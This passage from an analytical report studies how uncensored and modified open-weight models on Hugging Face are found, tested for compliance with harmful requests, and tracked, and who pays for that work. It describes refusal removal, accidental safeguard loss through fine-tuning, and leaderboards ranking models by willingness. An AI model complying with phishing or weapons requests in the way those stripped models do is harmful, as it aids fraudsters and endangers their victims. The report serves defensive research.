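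The annual report published with Palo Alto Networks' *Letter from our Chair*, which covers the year to July 2025, breaks revenue down by region and into products, subscriptions and support. It doesn't list AI security or file scanning separately. The $100 million is best treated as a rough upper limit on what customers were paying for file scanning through Prisma AIRS in mid-2026, and the true figure could be much lower.

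Even the whole Prisma AIRS package is a small part of Palo Alto Networks' business. Palo Alto Networks (2026) reported $9.10 billion in annual recurring revenue from its newer security products at the end of July, about 90 times the figure for Prisma AIRS. Companies spend far more on other kinds of computer security than on scanning model files, which is a minor addition to products that many of them already buy.

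JFrog's model scanning is also part of a wider set of products. JFrog announced the Hugging Face partnership alongside JFrog ML, a system for building, managing and monitoring AI models. Customers might choose JFrog ML mainly because it is convenient for their developers, so a sale would not show how much they valued the scanner.

Palo Alto Networks sells file scanning and red teaming together, so a customer can buy both to protect the AI systems it runs. This fits the idea that companies pay for whichever checks prevent their own losses. But because most large customers buy several parts of a package at once, the sales figures can't be used to estimate how many would pay for behavioral tests separately.

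### From scanning models to supplying them

Some security firms now want to supply models that companies can trust, as well as check the ones developers find themselves. In September 2026, Arora told investors that companies were starting to use a wider range of open-weight models and adapt them with their own data. In November, Palo Alto Networks announced plans to buy Applied Compute, which helps customers train and run open-weight models. Arora said the purchase would let Palo Alto deliver "secure open weight models" to its customers. JFrog's work with Nvidia similarly gives companies a set of approved models to choose from.

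A company could find it simpler to have a vendor check a limited number of models, and let employees use only those, than to judge the millions on a public hub. Security firms would then have less reason to look at the rest of the hub. An uncensored derivative useful mainly for fraud would never be approved, and the vendor could exclude it without finding out how dangerous it is.

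## What tracking the behavior of modified models takes

To find out how dangerous an uncensored model is, somebody has to run it and test what it will do. Bahrad Sokhansanj, an engineer and lawyer affiliated with Drexel University, did this for 20 such models in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025). He chose them from 8,608 repositories on Hugging Face whose names, tags or descriptions suggested that someone had weakened the model's safeguards. On average, the 20 models complied with 80.0% of his unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for five models that still had their developers' refusal training.

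Sokhansanj had no outside funding and ran one round of tests. Anyone monitoring behavior would also have to send harmless requests, compare each model with the original it was modified from, report dangerous models, and keep testing as people upload new versions.

### Finding derivatives and their parents

Sokhansanj's program searched Hugging Face for every model labeled with terms such as "uncensored" or "unfiltered". He then removed duplicates and models that don't generate text. On 9 September 2025 this left 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, or about 0.4% of the more than two million models on the hub.

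A keyword search misses any model whose maker describes it in other words or doesn't describe it at all. It also picks up models that may be no less safe than the originals. For example, "roleplay" was one of Sokhansanj's search terms, but a model can be trained to play characters in stories without changing what it refuses to do. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use uncensored models, describes finding these models on a large scale as the biggest barrier to studying them in depth.

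Sokhansanj also excluded image generators from the search because people modify and share them differently. In *Open Models, Open Risks*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured unsafe output from publicly shared image generators. They note that most earlier safety research on such models tested a few well-known ones in the laboratory.

Many of the 8,608 repositories probably hold copies of the same models. At least 4,609 contained GGUF files, meant for home computers, and a single account hosted 1,593 repositories. A monitor can easily recognize an exact copy under a new name by computing a short code from the file's contents, called a hash, and looking for matches. But if someone compresses the model or trains it slightly further, the hash changes completely. The monitor then has to decide whether to retest what may be the same model. Skipping the test saves money, but compression can change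 how a model behaves.

To see what a modification did, the monitor also needs to know the parent model. The uploader may have named it on the model's page, but the name isn't guaranteed to be correct. Sokhansanj inferred each model's family from its name, tags and settings, and he warns that some makers conceal the family.

Comparing the weights directly is more reliable and can take little computing power. *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, from the volunteer project Abliterlitics, compared twelve modified versions of a Google model with the original. The weight comparison took about two and a half hours on an ordinary processor, without a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs AI models. However, the project already knew which model was the parent. A monitor with an unlabeled model might have to compare it with many possible parents, and a merged model has more than one.

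### Choosing which models to test

Sokhansanj did not have the resources to test all 8,608 repositories. He kept models that could run on a powerful home computer, then favored large and recent ones within each family. His 20 models therefore cover the most common families and a range of sizes, but they are not a random sample. The 80.0% is an average for those 20, and the figure for the other 8,588 could be quite different.

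A monitor could instead start with the most popular models. The top 20 accounts in Sokhansanj's data received 85.8% of the recorded downloads, so checking their uploads would cover most of what people download. This would suit a monitor that wants to know what typical users run, but it could miss a little-known model that is unusually good at fraud.

### Running harmful and harmless requests

Sokhansanj used 50 prompts. DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model from China, wrote the first drafts, and he edited them by hand. He avoided the public test sets that safety researchers normally use, because the makers of uncensored models may have trained their models on them.

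The prompts varied widely in how much harm a helpful answer could do. One asked for a phishing script aimed at elderly people, which is close to what the fraudster with the fake bank letters wants. Nearly half concerned Chinese rules, including a request for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. Writing that poem is legal in most countries but counted as unsafe compliance, so the 80.0% average is a poor measure of how often a model would help with a crime. A better measure is the category that included the phishing script, where compliance rose from almost nothing in the unmodified models to more than 75% in the modified ones.

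Fifty prompts are also too few to rank individual models. If a model would comply with 80% of all such requests, its score on 50 of them could easily fall anywhere from about 69% to 91% by chance. The gap between Sokhansanj's two groups is much too large for chance to explain, but a ten-point difference between two uncensored models would mean little.

Most of his prompts were plain requests, which makes sense for models already modified to comply. Models that still sometimes refuse are harder to assess, because a user can rephrase the request and try again. *Guardrails Under Test*, the Combating Terrorism Center's study of how 27 models respond to requests a terrorist might make, used single prompts in three framings and treated the results as a lower bound. Longer conversations would probably get the models to comply more, but they take more time to run and grade.

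A monitor also needs to send harmless requests, because a model that produces nonsense or refuses everything will look safe on a test made up only of harmful ones. Sokhansanj sent no harmless requests and counted errors and nonsense as non-compliance, but these made up only about 3% of the modified models' answers.

Getting the models to run can take work. Abliterlitics found that six of the twelve Gemma variants had broken configuration files and that one of the twelve used outdated names for parts of its weights. The volunteer had to repair these files before the models would load. In a mathematics test, 92% of the responses were empty at first because the test's settings had sent the model into loops or cut off its reasoning. An automated monitor would have been badly wrong if it had recorded those empty responses as refusals.

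### Grading the answers

A person can grade a few hundred answers, but a monitor testing thousands of models would need a program to do it. The simplest kind looks for words that tend to appear in refusals or in helpful answers. When Abliterlitics compared such a program with an AI model that read each answer in full, the compliance rates they measured for the same Gemma variant differed by up to 13 points. The errors went in both directions, so a monitor couldn't correct for them by adding a constant.

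AI graders also vary a lot in how often they agree with a human grader. Sokhansanj sorted 300 answers into six categories himself and compared his verdicts with those of five AI models. Llama 3.3 70B chose the same category 57.3% of the time. On the simpler question of whether the tested model had complied, Llama agreed with him on 68.3% of answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the same category 99.3% of the time, so he used it for the full results.

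That near-perfect figure measures GPT-5's agreement with one person, who had also written the categories. Other people might have classified some answers differently, especially since "compliance" included partial compliance. GPT-5 is also a closed service that OpenAI could change or withdraw, making later rounds hard to compare with earlier ones. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b did nearly as well on the simpler question, agreeing with Sokhansanj on 94.3% of answers. A monitor could keep a copy and use the same grader for years.

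Even perfect grading of compliance doesn't show whether a model can cause harm. A model may refuse a question about dangerous biology that it could answer correctly, or answer readily and get everything wrong. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organization FAR.AI, describes tests that measure knowledge and willingness separately. Across Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights, larger models did better on a test of hazardous biological knowledge, and removing their safeguards did not remove that knowledge.

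The toolkit multiplies the two measurements to estimate a model's effective dangerous capability:

effective capability = accuracy on the knowledge test × share of dangerous requests answered

Suppose a model gets 60% of the knowledge questions right and answers 10% of the dangerous requests. Its score is the product of the two, 0.06. A modified version that gets 58% right but answers 90% of the requests scores 0.52, almost nine times as high. A much smaller model that gets only 30% right but answers every request scores 0.30. A test of refusals alone would rank the small model as the most dangerous of the three.

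A multiple-choice test gives only a rough estimate of what a modified model can do. With four options per question, a model that knows nothing will get about 25% right by guessing. Answering exam questions correctly is also not the same as guiding someone through a laboratory procedure, and the monitor would need a specialist to find out whether the model's instructions would work.

### Comparing a model with its parent

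Some models already comply with many unsafe requests when their developers release them. Of the five unmodified models Sokhansanj tested, a DeepSeek release built on Alibaba's Qwen complied with 39% of unsafe requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. Someone testing a derivative of the DeepSeek model might blame the person who modified it for behavior already present in DeepSeek's release.

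The best comparison is therefore between each modified model and its own parent. Sokhansanj mostly compared group averages, because the parents of most of his 20 modified models were not among the five he tested. Differences between families may account for part of the gap between 19.2% and 80.0%, but probably not much of it.

Comparing a modified model with its parent also shows how much ability it has lost. Combating Terrorism Center researchers warn that removing refusals can make a model perform measurably worse. Sokhansanj concluded that the makers of modified models did not need to sacrifice ability, but his tests offer little support for this. The modified models rarely produced errors or nonsense, but a model can write fluently while getting more of its facts wrong.

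Whether a model became dangerous through modification or was released that way matters little to a potential fraud victim, but it matters more for fixing the problem. If the parent model is at fault, its developer can improve the refusal training of the next release, whereas a deliberate modification calls for action by the hub or the person who uploaded it.

### Models that lose their refusals by accident

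A developer can weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. Further training changes the same weights that make the model refuse harmful requests, even if the new examples are about something else. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which training on as few as 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safeguards. Filtering the training data for toxic content doesn't prevent this, because these examples contain none.

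Laboratory results like these show what can happen, but not how often it happens to the models people share. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), Han and Takahashi of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology looked at public fine-tunes on Hugging Face. They began with about 2,700 derivatives of four small models and narrowed these down using keywords, an AI model that graded the documentation, and a manual review. The main study covers 14 models, including the parents, from the Llama and Qwen families.

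They tested the models on 15 public benchmarks covering harmful requests, help with cyberattacks, unnecessary refusals and general ability. Three AI graders judged each answer by majority vote. The table shows how the scores of some Llama fine-tunes differed from those of their parent, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. A negative number means the fine-tune was less safe than its parent in the first two columns and less capable in the third.

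| Llama fine-tune | Harmful requests | Cyberattack requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling model A | −5.7 | +4.3 | −12.0 |
| Tool-calling model B | −1.1 | −4.9 | −8.7 |
| Coding model | −3.1 | −2.1 | −12.4 |
| Cybersecurity agent | −2.0 | +16.2 | −9.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | +11.6 | −5.4 |
| Model with its refusals deliberately removed | −1.9 | +0.7 | −1.9 |
| Average of all eight tested | −4.9 | −4.8 | −9.5 |

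The average drop of 4.9 points on harmful requests overstates the effect of ordinary fine-tuning because the eight models include a version of Llama without the parent's instruction and safety training, which scored 17.5 points lower than the parent. Excluding that model, the average drop is 3.1 points, most of which comes from a single model that lost 14.2 points. Of the first five models in the table, four became somewhat less safe and one became safer, for an average drop of about one point.

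The Qwen fine-tunes showed no average drop in safety. Their main problem was that they refused more harmless requests than their parent model did. Four fine-tunes are too few to show that Qwen models are generally more robust. The sample also favors small, well-documented models, whose makers may be more careful than most.

Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, but the public models in this study suggest that the effect is uneven and often small. The unevenness makes monitoring harder, because nobody can tell from a fine-tune's purpose how it changed the model's refusals. The model whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals lost fewer points on harmful requests than one of the tool-calling models did. A keyword search would probably have missed that tool-calling model, though it would have found the one with its refusals removed.

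Some of these losses could hurt the company that runs the model, for example if its customer service assistant started helping people commit fraud. Han and Takahashi wrote their study with such companies in mind. They describe an organization that has downloaded someone else's fine-tune and must decide whether to use it, reject it or repair it first. Such a company has a reason to test the model it plans to use, but not the thousands it has rejected or never considered.

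### Reporting the results and starting again

A monitor has to be careful about publishing what it finds. A ranking of the models most willing to help with fraud would be useful to the police, but fraudsters could also use it to choose a model without testing any themselves. The monitor could send the names privately to the hub and publish only totals, but outsiders would then find it harder to check the work. Sokhansanj published his prompts, the models' answers and his code, which lets others repeat the study. It also lets the makers of uncensored models train on his prompts, so a second round would need new ones.

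The hub could act on many reports by dealing with fairly few accounts, since downloads are concentrated. But uploaders are often anonymous and can open new accounts.

A monitor also cannot see what people do with the models it tests, because the models run on users' own computers. The public radio station WYSU (2026) found mostly anecdotal evidence of such use, such as posts on X by people who said they had generated pornography with altered models. Monitoring online services would not fill this gap. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large service that offers many AI models over the internet.

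The results also go out of date, because a maker can replace the files on a page after the monitor has tested them. The monitor has to record which version it tested and check the page for changes. It also has to keep up with new uploads. People add 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. Testing them all would keep eight or nine GPUs running around the clock if each test took one GPU-hour, or 105 to 123 GPUs if each took 14.

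### What the computing would cost

The 14-hour figure comes from Abliterlitics' comparison of the Gemma variants, which took about 165 hours on one Nvidia RTX 5090 GPU to test twelve variants and their parent. Dividing the total among the twelve variants gives roughly 14 hours each. Tests of general ability took most of the time, and about a quarter of the total went to failed runs and repeating tests to verify the results. The main test of harmful requests, with 400 prompts, took only about an hour per model.

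By one count, the hub has 3,471 uncensored models, excluding copies. The next table applies both testing times to these models and to two million models, about as many as the whole hub had when Sokhansanj collected his data. It assumes, for illustration, that a GPU costs $2.50 an hour to rent, and the totals rise or fall in proportion to that price.

| Models tested | Harmful requests only (1 hour each) | Full comparison (about 14 hours each) |
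|---|---|---|
| 3,471 uncensored originals | 3,471 GPU-hours, about $8,700 | about 48,000 GPU-hours, about $120,000 |
| Two million models | 2 million GPU-hours, about $5 million | about 27.5 million GPU-hours, about $69 million |

Renting GPUs to test every uncensored original would thus cost about as much as the average Prisma AIRS customer pays Palo Alto Networks in a year, so computing costs alone probably don't explain why so little money goes into this work. Testing every model on the hub would cost hundreds of times as much, and the hub has since grown to more than 3 million models. But only a search that wide would reliably find the models that lost their safeguards by accident.

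A monitor could estimate the share of unsafe models to within five percentage points by testing a random sample of about 400. A full comparison of that many would take about 5,500 GPU-hours and cost less than $14,000, but it would leave nearly all the dangerous models on the hub unidentified.

These totals may be too high for small models. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data was about 8 billion weights, and models of that size usually run faster than one with 12 billion. Many models on the hub produce images or speech, or sort data into categories. A monitor would need different tests for these models or could skip them.

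The totals are too low for large models. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual precision, but the RTX 5090 has only 32 gigabytes of memory. The monitor would need several GPUs at once, or a more expensive kind. It could test a compressed version instead, but that version might behave differently from the original.

The table also leaves out the cost of the AI grader, which read 5,200 answers in the Gemma comparison. Abliterlitics did not track that cost. Storage and downloads would add to the total, and staff would probably add much more. The Gemma comparison took about three and a half weeks and used the GPU for just over a quarter of that time. At the same pace, one person would need almost 20 years to test 3,471 models. Automation would shorten this considerably, but someone would still have to repair broken files and look into strange results.

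The cost of expert tests of dangerous capability is the hardest to estimate. A chemist would have to judge whether a model's instructions could work, and a security specialist would have to try its attack code on a protected system. A monitor could not afford to do this for thousands of models, but it could use the cheap tests to pick out a few that are capable and comply with dangerous requests, then pay experts to examine those.

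## Who tracks modified models now, and who pays

Several groups already study uncensored models, so the work has some funding. But the security firms and academics among them have mostly published one-off studies. Those who keep their results up to date are mainly enthusiasts, who want to know which models refuse least.

### A security firm's count

One of the most detailed studies is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). 10a Labs, a US security firm, searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that suggest a model has lost its refusals, including some in Chinese and Japanese. It also went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. This turned up 17,727 candidates, which OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted into categories. About 30% were false matches. The rest, all published between January 2024 and early March 2026, consisted of:

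- 3,471 original uncensored models
- 8,164 compressed copies of uncensored models
- 547 merges
- 178 datasets that 10a Labs classed as malicious

10a Labs counted these models but did not test them, so we can't tell from its figures how many would help with a crime. No person checked GPT-5's decisions, and the firm did not measure how many models GPT-5 mislabeled or the search missed.

The count is also going out of date quickly. People published about 89 new originals a month until November 2025, when a free tool cut the work to a single command and the average rose to about 338. If that pace continued, about 2,000 more had appeared by the time 10a Labs published its report in September 2026.

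The firm also searched GitHub, a site where developers share code, for applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. It found 1,643 and classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were for hacking, fraud, writing malware, or producing content that requires a model without safeguards. It classed the other 75% as ambiguous and none as harmless. Few of the applications seem popular, since they average about seven stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark a project.

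*Consiglieres in the Shadow*, the 2025 study of uncensored models in crime, gives a much lower figure. Two security professionals spent seven days reviewing GitHub projects by hand. They found 229 applications that used an uncensored model and considered 14 of them, or 6%, malicious. The gap suggests that 10a Labs' 25% depends heavily on its definition of "malicious" and on GPT-5's judgment. It doesn't show that misuse has grown, because the two studies cover different periods and define "malicious" differently.

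10a Labs sells this kind of expertise. Its job advertisement *AI Red Teamer, Cyber* describes its customers as leading AI developers, some of the largest US companies and global technology platforms. They buy red teaming, model evaluations and threat intelligence (information about who is attacking or misusing their systems and how). Built In's company profile, *10a Labs*, lists 28 employees.

The report is therefore a kind of commercial work, because it shows potential customers what 10a Labs can find, much as free file scans advertise Protect AI's paid product. But 10a Labs names no funder for the study and no customer that pays it to track modified models continuously. Tracking need not cost such a firm much. The job advertisement offers a red teamer $100,000 to $120,000 a year, and renting the GPUs for a full comparison of all 3,471 originals would cost about the same.

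Another security firm, Alice, tested models it had modified itself rather than ones other people had shared. Orr (2026), in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, reports that the company removed the refusals from six models and sent each one 110 dangerous requests, on subjects ranging from phishing to chemical weapons. The modified models complied with 96% to 100% of them. The test shows how easily refusals can be removed, but it is a poor guide to how modified models on the hub behave. Abliterlitics tested twelve public versions of one Google model and found that they complied with 24% to 90% of a different set of harmful requests. The lowest figure came from a version meant to loosen refusals only on hacking. Orr's article ends by promoting Alice's service for detecting dangerous AI activity.

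### Why copies outlast the original

Compressed copies make uncensored models hard to remove. Other people make them and upload them to their own accounts, so if Hugging Face takes down an original, the copies stay online until somebody finds them too.

10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies per original, but popular originals have many more. One account published 192 originals, and other people made roughly 1,800 copies of them, or more than nine for each. A monitor that reported only the originals would leave most of the files online.

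Copies also spread to websites that Hugging Face doesn't control. Of the GitHub applications 10a Labs found, 43% mention Ollama, a program with its own model library, in their instructions, while only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified 11,598 models on Hugging Face, searched for them on five other hubs, and found 33% on at least one. OpenCSG had 2,473 of the models and ModelScope had 1,670.

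However, three Hugging Face accounts made 52% of the compressed copies in 10a Labs' data, so removing those accounts would affect far more downloads than removing three typical makers of originals. It could also affect ordinary users, because one of the three converts models in bulk, and only 364 of the more than 26,000 models it has uploaded are uncensored copies.

Another of the three accounts, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs does not say whether the hub or the owner removed it. The firm says the models survive as copies elsewhere, but does not say how many. If most of them are gone, removing the big copying accounts may work better than the firm's warnings about persistence suggest. Repeating the count would show whether they are gone and whether other accounts have replaced the missing copies.

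### Finding models through their relatives

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Zilong Lin and three colleagues, most of them at two US universities, used the relationships between models to find ones that a keyword search misses. For example, one model's maker did not mention on its page whether it had any safeguards, but did say it was trained on a dataset known to contain harmful content, which is a good reason to suspect the model.

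The researchers collected 17,104 language models from Hugging Face, mostly through keyword searches, along with 1,309 datasets that people had used to train them. They mapped each model to the models and datasets it came from. They then labeled 1,218 models as uncensored and another 1,218 as censored, and labeled 171 of the datasets similarly. A machine-learning program trained on these examples used the links to classify the rest. It identified 11,598 uncensored models as of July 2025.

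On the labeled models, the program was right about 99% of the time, compared with 74% for a simple keyword search. The 99% mainly measures how well the program agreed with the models' descriptions, because the researchers chose the labels by reading the same descriptions the program read. The comparison is also less impressive than it looks because the censored examples came from well-known organizations, whose pages probably look quite different from a hobbyist's.

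A separate test of behavior is more convincing. The researchers sent 55 harmful requests to 84 of the models that the program had classed as uncensored and to 22 that it had classed as censored. The first group answered 69% of the requests, and the second answered 23%. The program had identified a group of models that refused less, but its labels did not show how much less any particular model refused.

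The 11,598 models also include some that nobody had modified to remove refusals, because Lin and his colleagues counted any model without proper safeguards, even if it had never had any. At least seven of the ten most downloaded were the original developers' releases, and those seven account for about 40% of all downloads in the study. The download totals are therefore a poor measure of demand for uncensored derivatives.

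About three quarters of the 11,598 models were compressed copies, leaving roughly 3,000 others. 10a Labs counted a similar number of originals, 3,471, but the two studies define their models so differently that the similarity may be a coincidence.

The main text of the paper names no funder. Both universities are public, so public money probably covered at least some of the researchers' time. The researchers reported their findings to Hugging Face and five other hubs, and two of these, OpenCSG and WiseModel, promised to use the findings to improve their services. This could mean dealing with thousands of models for OpenCSG, but WiseModel had only one. The researchers report no such promise from Hugging Face, where all the models came from.

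### Enthusiasts who run the same tests

People who want uncensored models also need to know which ones refuse least and which still work well. Some have built tests much like those a safety researcher would use.

The UGI ("Uncensored General Intelligence") Leaderboard is a public ranking on Hugging Face. According to Olga's *UGI Leaderboard on LLM Explorer*, it tests models on sensitive and controversial topics, using secret questions so that nobody can train a model to do well on them. One score measures how much a model knows about these topics, and another how willing it is to discuss them. LLM Explorer, a directory of language models, added the leaderboard because more of its visitors were searching for uncensored models.

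Another user's tool, *UGI Index*, combines the leaderboard's scores into a single number and recommends the best uncensored model for a computer with a given amount of memory:

index = (3 × uncensored knowledge + 2 × general intelligence + writing quality) × willingness

FAR.AI's formula for dangerous capability is nearly the same as the leaderboard's, though a high score is a warning from FAR.AI and a recommendation on the leaderboard. The leaderboard also covers topics other than crime, so the two scores would not always rank the same models highest, but a model that knows a lot and refuses nothing would score well on both.

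The same is true of Abliterlitics, the volunteer project that compared the twelve Google derivatives. Its table ranks them from most to least compliant, based on how many of 400 harmful requests they answered. The volunteer recommends one version as the "best trade-off" because it complied with 86% of the requests and lost little of its ability, and labels two others "avoid" because they complied less and lost more ability. A safety team could use the same measurements to decide which models to report first.

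Businesses that sell access to uncensored models also have a reason to measure refusals. According to 10a Labs, the AI service Venice.ai commissioned an uncensored model from a well-known maker and reported that it refused only 2.2% of requests. Other people then made 73 copies of it on Hugging Face. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified 52 web applications running on uncensored models, and about 71% of them charged for credits or a subscription. So customers pay for models that refuse less, and some of that money goes into making new ones.

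Enthusiasts' work can still help researchers. Lin and his colleagues used uncensored models as training examples and took 352 of them from LLM Explorer's list. A monitor could similarly use the leaderboards to decide which new models to test first, though it would have to trust measurements made by people with a different aim.

### One-off studies and continuous tracking

Enthusiasts also do most of the work that continues after publication. DontPlanToEnd, the pseudonymous user who runs the UGI Leaderboard, was still updating it in mid-2026, and visitors were asking for tests of newly released models. DontPlanToEnd used to prompt each model by hand, and in *Next Leaderboard Update Plans. Open to suggestions* hoped to find time over the winter to automate the work. The only visible sign of funding is the images in the *UGI-Leaderboard* files inviting donations through the website Ko-fi.

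A private company runs a separate public catalog of models modified to remove their refusals, and updates it every hour. By the company's count, it covers more than 15,000 models from over 3,600 makers. The catalog records when each model appeared, which model it came from and whether it has since disappeared. A monitor would need this kind of record to follow copies after a takedown, but the catalog's description mentions no tests of what the models will do.

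| Effort | Who pays | Does it continue? | Who uses the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | Apparently the firm itself | One count, to March 2026 | No customer named |
| Orr | Apparently his company, Alice | One test, published in April 2026 | Readers, including potential customers |
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Probably the universities, at least in part | One count, to July 2025 | Two smaller hubs promised to |
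| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | No outside funding | One round of tests | Other researchers, including 10a Labs |
| Abliterlitics | A volunteer | New comparisons for different models | People choosing a model |
| UGI Leaderboard | The maintainer, perhaps with donations | Regular updates | People choosing a model |
| Public catalog | The company that runs it | Hourly updates | People following new releases |

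The difference probably depends largely on who asks for the results. People who want an uncensored version of a new model ask the leaderboard's maintainer to test it, while potential fraud victims make no such requests. A security firm can attract attention with one alarming report but may gain little from repeating it every month unless a customer pays. Academics can publish a new method for finding models, but they are less likely to get the tenth round of the same count into a journal.

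These studies don't settle whether anyone tracks modified models privately. Threat intelligence firms usually share their findings only with the customer, so a developer could be paying for regular reports on modified versions of its models without outsiders knowing. Such reports would clearly be useful to some developers, such as Meta and Alibaba. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families each account for roughly 30% of the uncensored repositories 10a Labs found, so each company could cover a large share of the problem by tracking only models derived from its own.

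Governments could also do this work without publishing it. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test advanced AI models, and some of the same skills would be useful for testing derivatives. The US center is part of NIST, which worked on TrojAI, a publicly funded program that studied modified models but looked only for backdoors. It is unclear whether either body also tracks uncensored models.

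Hugging Face is in the best position to track modified models because it sees every upload and knows how often people download each file. But according to *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, it acts against uncensored models only after users report them, even though the researchers consider uploading such models a breach of its content policy. About 17% of the uncensored models they identified carried a "not for all audiences" label. The researchers took this as a sign of moderation, but uploaders can add the label themselves. Hugging Face scans public files for malware without waiting for complaints, and the researchers urged hubs to check for uncensored models proactively too.

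## Why buyers pay to prevent their own losses

Economists described a similar gap in computer security long before people shared AI models. In early 2000, attackers took over poorly protected computers on university networks and used them to flood Yahoo and other large websites with more traffic than they could handle. In *Managing Online Security Risks*, a New York Times column, the economist Hal Varian (2000) pointed out that the takeovers were a nuisance to the universities, but that the universities did not bear most of the cost of the attack on Yahoo.

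In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the computer scientist Ross Anderson illustrates Varian's point with hypothetical dollar amounts. Computer users might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect their own machines, but they probably wouldn't spend even $1 to stop attackers from using those machines against Amazon or Microsoft. Anderson and Moore later made the same argument in *Information Security Economics*, with $20 in place of $100.

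In Varian's example, only the victim changes. The user would install software on the same computer either way, so the difficulty of the check can't explain the difference in spending. But the example is a thought experiment, so it shows how people would spend if they cared mainly about their own losses and doesn't prove that they do.

Anderson expects problems wherever the party who could protect a system is not the party who would suffer if it failed. Several of the parties involved in sharing models are in this position:

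| In the attacks of 2000 | With shared models | What they stand to lose |
|---|---|---|
| A computer owner protecting their own files | A company checking the models it uses | Its own data and money |
| The attackers | A fraudster running an uncensored model | Little, and they expect to gain |
| Universities with poorly protected computers | Developers whose models other people modify | Perhaps some reputation |
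| Network operators carrying the traffic | Hubs hosting the modified models | Perhaps some reputation, or trouble with the authorities |
| Yahoo and the other websites | People who receive the fraudster's letters | Their savings |

The comparison isn't exact. A university could secure its computers after an attack, but a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The victims also differ, because Yahoo knew it had been attacked and could pay for better defenses, while someone who might receive a fraudulent letter next year doesn't yet know they're at risk.

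### What a check is worth to its buyer

Companies will protect their assets "only up to their value to that company", as the security writer Bruce Schneier put it in a 2005 post, one of his *Entries Tagged "externalities"*. Harm that falls on other people is what economists call a negative externality. For a buyer who cares only about its own losses, this gives a simple rule:

most the buyer will pay = s × H

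H is the total expected harm that the check prevents, including harm to others, and s is the share that the buyer would have suffered.

Suppose a company loads 200 models a year and 1 in 2,000 is malicious, so it loads a malicious one about once every ten years. If an infection costs the company $2 million, its expected loss is $200,000 a year. A scanner that stops 80% of infections prevents $160,000 of that loss. The company would have borne the whole loss, so s is 1 and the scanner is worth up to $160,000 a year.

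All these numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If only 1 model in 20,000 were malicious, the scanner would be worth $16,000. The company should also subtract the protection it already gets for free. If its developers already prevented half the infections by following the labels on Hugging Face, a paid scanner that stopped 80% would add only 30 percentage points, worth $60,000.

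Now suppose a monitoring service that costs $3 million a year could prevent $10 million a year of harm by finding dangerous modified models and getting enough of them removed. Each of 1,000 companies that might pay for it bears 0.01% of that harm, perhaps because it refunds a few defrauded customers, and people outside the companies bear the other 90%. The service is worth $1,000 to each company and only $1 million to all of them together, so nobody builds it, although it would prevent $7 million more harm than it costs. The companies would have to bear 30% of the harm, instead of 10%, for the service to be worth $3 million to them.

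The monitoring service prevents more than 60 times as much harm as one company's scanner, yet the company would pay 160 times as much for the scanner.

The same rule applies to checking files and checking behavior. If a company thinks there is a 5% chance that its coding assistant will cause it a $2 million loss, a behavioral test that halves this risk is worth $50,000 to it. Companies can also spend too little on file scanning. Suppose each infection costs the first company $2 million and also does $1 million of harm to its customers, whom it doesn't have to compensate. The scanner would then prevent $240,000 of harm a year, but the company would still pay no more than $160,000. If the scanner cost $200,000, the company would turn it down even though it would prevent more harm than it cost.

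Nobody can measure s very precisely. It can include fines, lost customers and damage to a company's reputation as well as direct losses. Some people also pay to prevent harm to others without getting anything back. If s could include every possible motive, the rule would fit any purchase, so it couldn't explain why companies buy some things and not others. Testing the rule requires estimating a company's losses before looking at what it buys.

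### Why companies don't share the cost

The service would raise $1 million only if every company paid what the monitoring is worth to it. But if the service publishes its warnings, they also help companies that paid nothing. Each company can keep its $1,000 and hope that the other 999 pay, since its own contribution makes almost no difference to whether the service goes ahead. This free riding could leave the service with much less than $1 million.

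One company with a large enough stake could solve the problem by paying for the whole service itself. Anderson and Moore describe a model by Varian in which security depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. Those who gain most relative to their costs tend to do the work, and everyone else free-rides. If one bank bore 35% of the harm in the example, the service would be worth $3.5 million to it, so it would pay the full $3 million even if nobody else contributed.

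In other cases, one person's precautions can make other people less careful. Anderson and Moore give the example of an apartment owner who installs a sprinkler system, which lowers the neighbors' risk of fire and gives them less reason to install their own. The outcome can range from everyone taking precautions to nobody doing so, depending on how well people coordinate. Monitoring could have the same problem if each hub left the work to a larger hub.

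File scanning mostly avoids these problems, because a company that blocks malware on its own network benefits even if no other company does the same. Two widely used internet security tools, SSH and IPsec, spread because each organization could benefit from adopting them internally without waiting for others. By contrast, Anderson and Moore noted that it was hard to get people to adopt more secure versions of the systems that look up internet addresses and route traffic, because everyone might wait for others to go first.

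A monitoring firm could try to prevent free riding by selling its warnings privately. iDefense and Tipping Point did this with software flaws. They bought information about undisclosed flaws and shared it with their customers and the software's maker, so that their customers could update their defenses before anyone else. This works because a customer that learns of a flaw can protect its own network. A bank that learned the name of an uncensored model could not stop a fraudster from running the model at home, so the warning would be worth much less to the bank.

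People who upload models could instead pay for a certificate showing that an independent firm has tested their models. But the worst sellers can have the strongest reason to buy one. Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* cites Edelman's finding that about 3% of websites were malicious, compared with 8% of those certified by one large vendor. Makers of uncensored models, by contrast, advertise the lack of refusals, so they have little reason to pay for a test that would mark their models as dangerous.

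### Why the victims don't pay

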